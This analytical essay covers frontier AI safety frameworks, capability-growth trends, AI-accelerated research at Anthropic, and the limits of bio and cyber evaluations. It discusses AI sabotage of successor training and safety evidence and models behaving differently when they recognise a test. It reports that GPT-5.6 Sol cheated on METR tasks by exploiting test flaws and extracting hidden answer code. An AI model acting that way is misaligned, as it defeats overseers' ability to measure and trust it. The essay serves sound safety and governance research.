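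The severity criterion excludes many harms that most people would call disasters. The Frontier Model Forum mentions damage in the tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI's threshold is in the hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would meet the Forum's test but not OpenAI's. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, classifies any event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

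The "net new" criterion excludes harms that people could already cause just as easily without AI. As with uplift, the result depends on the baseline. A developer that compares its model with whatever is available today can respond to changing conditions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to a risk that keeps growing. The Forum does not choose between this approach and a fixed baseline, which it says could hold back a careful developer while its rivals continue with weaker safeguards.

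The Forum's credibility test is the most permissive part of its list. The Forum requires "a credible pathway to extreme harm" and says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. It also tells developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without "becoming overly speculative", but doesn't explain how to judge what is too speculative. A developer could therefore cite this passage to justify either including or excluding self-replicating AI.

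### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to a safety level, which was a fixed set of safeguards. It had specified the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later levels largely undefined. When it released version 3 of its framework, Anthropic explained that it had hoped to define those levels once it knew more about the models that would need them.

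Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer lists safeguards for future levels. Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid" because nobody could say in detail which tests or safeguards later models would need. The policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each of four thresholds that the relevant harm will remain unlikely. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research.

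In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says a list of safeguards makes sense when people have a good idea of what belongs on it. He thinks this is at least moderately true of the safeguards Anthropic already uses against novices seeking known weapons, but much less true of safeguards for models that could automate research. For those models, he prefers something like drug regulation, in which the developer has to make a case for safety but can choose how.

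A drawback of flexibility is that people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic admits this and would like independent bodies to judge the arguments across the industry. For now, its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

#### When a risk is "merely plausible"

The sabotage threshold shows how a company can include a threat before there is much evidence for it. An AI system widely used inside a developer could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and make a later catastrophe more likely. A system reaches the threshold if it could plausibly do this when something directed it toward that goal, whether or not anyone has shown that it is inclined to.

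Anthropic says that while the risk is "merely plausible", the safety case may be relatively simple and rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably need more support, such as restrictions on the model's access, monitoring of its behaviour, or evidence that it is not inclined to deceive its users. This is a sensible way to handle distant threats because including them early takes little work, and the developer has already set out what it will need later.

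But a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm can fail all at once. If the next model can sabotage its developer without being noticed, the argument no longer holds, so the developer has to start building the safeguards that will replace it before then.

#### What happened to the pledge to pause

Anthropic called its 2025 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, though according to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

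Version 3 removed the pledge, and Anthropic now promises delays only in certain competitive situations. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. By version 3.4, the policy says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. These additions make clear to employees and the public that a pause is possible, but they don't commit the company to one.

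Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change. He never saw a voluntary pause as a core aim of these policies, which he hoped would push companies to work faster on safeguards. He believes this partly succeeded, because Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work than it would have without the policy. But he understood the next level to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without stopping or drastically slowing development, perhaps for years.

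He also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have such serious consequences. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also argues that a pause in the grey zone would achieve little, because outsiders would see no clear danger and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

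Anthropic's official explanation is similar, but adds that the political climate had turned against regulation and that RAND considers the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is the most persuasive part of his case because it is an awkward admission about a policy he helped run. But removing the consequences of crossing a threshold also removes much of its protection. A company could instead keep the pause and reduce the pressure by letting independent evaluators decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. This would not address competition, and Karnofsky says Anthropic has little experience with outside reviewers who could take on this role.

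The change also affected trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He regards the change as a broken promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. GovAI also viewed the change negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do over a pledge it would probably not keep. It worries that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's new Risk Reports.

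#### How the list changed after February

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment". GovAI notes that the policy gives no reason for these removals and suggests that Anthropic may have decided these threats were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the mechanism was implausible, the likelihood too low or the harm too small.

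Anthropic has also revised the thresholds it kept. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons required potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The current version requires only damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse. But the model must now be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help a weapons team significantly. A given model could therefore be closer to the threshold or further from it than before.

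The threshold for automated research has proved even harder to define, and Anthropic revised it twice between February and July 2026. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

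This makes sense as a measure of warning time, which depends on how fast models improve, not on who does the research. It is less suitable for judging control, because an AI system that does most of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it, even if overall progress is steady. The sabotage threshold has to cover that case.

### What the laws add

California, New York and the EU have all turned company frameworks into legal obligations. Developers who sign the EU code have to supply a framework that meets its criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish one from January 2027.

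California's SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the companies' frameworks do. It applies to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is at least a hundred times higher. But SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, which excludes damage that accumulates over many small ones, and the harm must come through certain routes, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

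The EU code is broader. It includes manipulation and requires safety margins that allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. Of these texts, it comes closest to imposing a legal duty to prepare for sudden gains, although developers still decide how wide the margins should be.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines also give companies that care about liability a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a violation is easier to prove when a company has said precisely what it will do about a threat.

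Anthropic now keeps its legal obligations in a separate document from its voluntary policy. It says the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, while the compliance document uses California's definition. Anthropic therefore has two lists of threats. The legal list has a lower threshold for harm, but Anthropic can update the voluntary list more quickly in response to new ideas about what might go wrong.

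### What independent reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

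The scores are low partly because AI risk management is young. They measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, so a careful company with a vague document could score lower than a careless one with a detailed document.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They defined their risk categories in advance and gave no process for finding risks outside them. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers do study how people use their models after release and consult experts in fields their current categories don't cover. These are good ways to find threats that are already developing, but they are less likely to reveal a threat that will appear only with much more capable models.

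Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize the same gap more severely. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but speak for themselves. They believe superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it still can't detect. They found some effort on the first two tasks and almost none on the third.

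Anthropic's 2025 policy left out persuasion because too little was known about it, yet promised a compelling case that no threat model outside the company's evaluations represented a substantial amount of risk. A company can't make that case about a threat it says it doesn't understand, because it would need some reason to believe the danger was small.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate total risk, including from threats nobody has identified, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, giving the developers' side, says that AI developers mostly make qualitative estimates or rely on expert opinion because they have no long record of failures to calculate from. A single figure for unknown threats would be close to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but reply that a guess others can criticize is better than treating whatever the framework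 omits as negligible.

This criticism came before the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third version of Anthropic's, which both address part of it. OpenAI's framework now has a category for threats it can't yet measure. Anthropic must assess overall risk in its Risk Reports and explain how it chose its threat models. Neither framework specifies how much risk the company will accept from threats it has missed.

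## Do dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or suddenly?

The EU code requires developers to allow for later gains in capability, and they need a wider safety margin if those gains come suddenly. But "sudden" AI progress can mean three different things.

People who call a capability gain sudden may mean one of three things. Progress may have broken from its trend, so that a forecast based on earlier models would have been wrong. The trend may be fast but predictable, as when an ability doubles every four months and so grows eightfold in a year. Or a steady trend may have crossed a practical threshold, as when a model that always failed partway through an attack begins to complete it. Any of these can exceed a safety margin. A developer prepares for a break in the trend by allowing for jumps, for a fast trend by building safeguards sooner, and for a practical threshold by testing the separate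 steps of a task before a model can do all of them.

### What the measured trends show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

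This was an increase in the rate of progress, which is less dangerous than a leap by a single model. Someone who kept extending the old trend from April 2024 would have been only 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two, and could have noticed the error while it was small.

Growth in the ECI has not sped up again since then. From September 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, two separate straight lines predicted better than the alternatives, including a curve that keeps getting steeper.

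METR's time horizons show a similar trend with more noise. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is about a threefold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to those figures, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth each year. It warns that the tasks all involve coding, which developers work especially hard on. Epoch AI estimates that growth in this series accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

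A single new model's result is weak evidence about which doubling time is right. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of growth even on the fast trend. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit. With an interval that wide, researchers could miss a real break from the trend or mistake an ordinary model for one.

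The best candidate for a recent break in trend is in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates how long a cyber task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Under the new estimate, a developer that needs eighteen months of warning must allow for about fourteenfold growth over that period, up from about fivefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

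AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its tests are a poor guide at this level, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Todd suggested at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in computing power might explain Mythos, in which case Anthropic might be unable to repeat the gain. GPT-5.5 also beat the trend, so the explanation is less likely to be something peculiar to one company's model, but two models are still a very small sample.

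### How steady progress produces an abrupt result

AISI also runs "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Small improvements can take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing, so a first success may not reflect a sudden jump in capability.

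Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | More than 99% |

A tester who gave the model ten attempts and recorded only whether it finished the task would probably see no successes if the model got 90 percent of steps right, and would very likely see at least one at 95 percent. The model's error rate would have fallen from one in ten steps to one in twenty, which is a good improvement but hardly a new kind of ability.

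In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. If the steps were independent, those results would correspond to about 98.4 and 96.3 percent success at each step. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the two models really differ.

Real steps are not independent. A model that misunderstands the network early on may make a string of related mistakes. A model that notices an error can go back and try another route, so one failure need not end the attempt. The steps also differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can block everything after it. If a model succeeds 99.5 percent of the time at 31 of the 32 steps and 5 percent of the time at the other, it completes the attack about 4 percent of the time. If it learns to do the hard step 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack 77 percent of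 the time. In this case one skill really does improve suddenly, but the average success rate across all the steps rises only from about 97 to 99 percent.

Testers get more warning from how far a model got, and where it stopped, than from whether it finished. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the amount of text the model processed. Performance was still likely to improve beyond the largest allowance AISI tried, which was 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests. An attacker with a bigger budget may therefore cross the threshold with a model that failed the official test, without any further training. A developer can also improve a model without changing its name. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

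A real attack requires more capability than AISI's simulations, which use small, undefended networks and give the model access at the start. A model with a 30 percent success rate has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but on a defended network the first failed attempt might alert someone.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tests, performance stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a developer could test every model carefully and find nothing dangerous until it built a model that had such an ability.

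Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method produced many of the jumps. An arithmetic test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer works like the 32-step attack, because every digit has to be right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

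The choice of scoring method explains many jumps well, but that is less comforting than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack that needs 32 steps fails if the attacker completes only 31, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the realistic method. The smooth measure helps only if testers choose it before an ability appears, and the right measure is much easier to find afterward.

Later work also found jumps that partial credit does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring was continuous. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise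 would. In some cases, this let the researchers predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which is about as far ahead as Anthropic's old fourfold testing interval. But they used standard language tests, and a developer that wants to predict weapons capabilities this way would have to train a model on dangerous tasks.

### How often technologies jump

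The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common sudden leaps are. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search by the research project AI Impacts for cases where a technology leapt ahead of its trend. The project measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten clear leaps of more than a century, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive.

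Large jumps do happen, but these numbers do not give the chance of one in AI. The project looked for cases partly by asking people to suggest discontinuities, so jumps are probably more common in its collection than in technology generally. The result also depends on the measure, since an invention can be far ahead on speed but ordinary on cost.

The bigger difficulty is that jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate. Explosives had been improving slowly, so one invention could add a century's worth of progress. AI already improves quickly. At 15 points a year, a jump worth ten years would add 150 points to the ECI, while on Epoch's rates the best score rose by only about 55 points between the end of 2021 and September 2026. By this standard, AI could go decades without a notable discontinuity, even though a jump worth thirteen months would be enough to put a developer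 with a year's margin in trouble.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could cause a much larger jump, because each model would help its developer build the next one sooner. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

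The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

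The true acceleration may be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One explanation METR offers for the difference is that Anthropic's older models were scored too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

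Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help other developers go faster too. The second reason is fair, but everyone else must still rely on METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team.

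#### How much help a doubling would take

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more computing power and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

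Better software in turn requires researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their output has to rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times the output. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

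In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a similar gain, about twelve times on average. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. In a July note, METR (2026) had reasoned instead from Anthropic's code. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Under a standard economic model, a researcher who had spent half their time coding would be about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight), assuming that the code is as good as before and that AI helps with nothing else.

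Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally. If researchers had only a third of the weight, a threefold speed-up in software would require 27 times the output, more than twice what the staff claim. AI would then probably account for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

#### Recognizing the acceleration

Anthropic was slow to conclude that its pace had doubled, and a doubling is one way to cross its threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic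 risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing does not identify those models or give the expected acceleration. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

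If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic reached its decision. At twice the old pace, that is equivalent to almost eight months of earlier progress. A week before the announcement, Anthropic had added to the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) thought that growing automation was unlikely to surprise developers. They may be right about automation itself, which a company can track by measuring how much code its models write and asking staff how useful the models are. But automation's effect on the pace of progress is harder to detect in time, because test scores arrive after the research that produced them and it takes several scores to establish a trend.

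#### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra warns that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Her own argument also gives grounds to doubt this, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its doubled pace. For the pace to keep rising, better models have to add research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find (the comparison between λ and β in Shah and colleagues' model). One year of data from one company is not enough to show that they will.

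METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion. METR was also told that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, and that AI working fully autonomously still contributes less. A developer that starts to rely on autonomous research could see a second acceleration that the data so far do not reflect.

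Clymer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI agents reach the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions within about a year, with the help of only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The agents might get there by improving the algorithms they run on, or by generating their own training data and getting better at learning from it. They call both routes speculative and accept that the scenario may never happen, but include it because most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare.

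#### What outsiders see

Even steady progress inside a company can reach everyone else as a sudden jump. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation no longer holds once the internal models are included.

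Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the British and American institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. If a company trains three generations between releases, a government that tests only at release sees all three gains at once. Even if the developer tests its own models often, that doesn't help the government or the hospitals and banks that depend on its warnings. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing internal models continuously, and want developers to tell their home governments quickly when AI-accelerated research produces a potentially catastrophic capability.

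## What tests can and cannot rule out

Testing internal models continuously, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, helps only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Telling them apart is easiest when models are weak. As models improve, testers need harder and slower tests, and the results become more difficult to interpret.

### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

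Failing a test of an easy task is stronger evidence than passing it when the dangerous task requires the easy one. A model that can't find the mistake in a written account of a failed experiment can't help a novice whose own experiment has gone wrong. Finding the mistake meets only one of the many requirements for giving that help.

Karnofsky bases his advice to testers on this asymmetry. They can use any test that is easy to run if they can argue that a model would have to pass it before it could do the dangerous task. A model that fails might still be able to do the dangerous task, either because it would have done better if the testers had tried harder or because the easier task isn't a prerequisite after all.

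Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 show how the second mistake could happen. Anthropic asked its models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The models could do one or the other, but none could do both. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model could not reliably do both either. These failures are reassuring if every supplier screens orders. But an attacker who could avoid screening would not need a model that can defeat it, so the test would rule out much less.

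### Limit evals

The hardest tests are Karnofsky's "limit evals", which developers could, in principle, run within a year or so. For the weapons threat, an amateur would attempt the harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, with the model guiding them from start to finish. For cyberattacks, hackers as skilled as those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as any that the top programmes have carried out. The targets would be organizations that had agreed to take part. Karnofsky cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

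A limit eval is useful even if nobody runs it, because testers can use it as a standard for tests that are easier to run. A model that fails one of these tests should be very likely to fail the limit eval too.

A model that passes a limit eval may still lack the dangerous capability, since success in a controlled test does not guarantee success outside it. But nobody has a harder test that could show that the model lacks it. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous and act accordingly, even if the safeguards are burdensome. The safeguards should therefore be ready before the developer runs the eval.

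Karnofsky also suggests limit evals as a backstop if capabilities advance rapidly, but they may be too slow for this. The largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology took eight weeks, and its results appeared almost six months after it ended.

### Trials with people

The early trials tested planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult and planned a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility and found no statistically significant difference between those made with and without an AI model.

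Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities, but a comparison of twelve teams cannot establish this, especially as the researchers thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI. They also did not measure how far the models were from being useful. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating this exercise, or another from the same period, as conclusive.

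Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. That is 2.53 times as high, compared with 1.53 times for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and Opus 4 was below that limit. The company still decided the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. This was reasonable with groups so small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been just over the limit.

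The trial was also better suited to reassuring Anthropic than to proving danger, because it could not have shown the uplift of at least five times that Anthropic's threat analysis associated with significant additional risk. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given an uplift of only four times.

Trials like this were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

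*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction in the techniques. 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

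The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Opus 4 was available in both trials, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the difference in results. Helping someone write a better plan is much easier than helping them finish the work.

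### What "no significant difference" allows

In the laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet-only rate of 6.6 percent as exact, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent. That range includes Karnofsky's suggested tripwire of a 10 percent chance of success, but his figure is for producing and releasing a weapon, and the trial covered only part of that work.

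The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would most likely have found no significant difference even if AI had doubled them.

A trial can also miss an effect because its tasks are too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so there was little room for AI to improve the results.

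To get more information from their data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

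Partial progress suggests that AI gave a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. In cell culture, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. As with the simulated 32-step network attack, counting only complete successes would have hidden most of this.

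The results were also out of date when they appeared. GPT-5 became available to participants 15 days before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. If capability doubled every four months, it would have grown about 2.8 times between the last session and February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published, although that pace comes from software tasks and may differ in biology. *RSP Evaluations* describes a later virology trial in which people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

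### Why tests underestimate models

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does in a test and how well it could do if someone used it skilfully. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of those with access to it never uploaded an image, although Karnofsky's threat model assumes a novice who sends photos of the work. More practice might not have closed the gap, because people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues still think more proficient users might achieve more, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

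A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 if testers counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic prefers the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That makes sense when the attacker can't check the answers, but some laboratory work is easy to check. People in the laboratory trial could send DNA samples for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. For steps like this, an attacker could try several answers and keep the one that worked.

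Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that better supporting software or more computing power can also improve a model after the test, without retraining. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which held back people trying to assemble DNA. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. An attacker with such a tool might get past this obstacle even if the general models had not improved.

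Inexpensive tests are becoming less useful. On one set of virology questions, human experts averaged 22 percent, and Anthropic's models had already passed that level before Opus 4. Anthropic also used a software task to rule out the ability to do two to eight hours of engineering work. The test could rule this out only if a model did the task well in at most 20 percent of attempts, and Opus 4 did it well in 33 percent.

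Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

### When the score depends on how you count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test software or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

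| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
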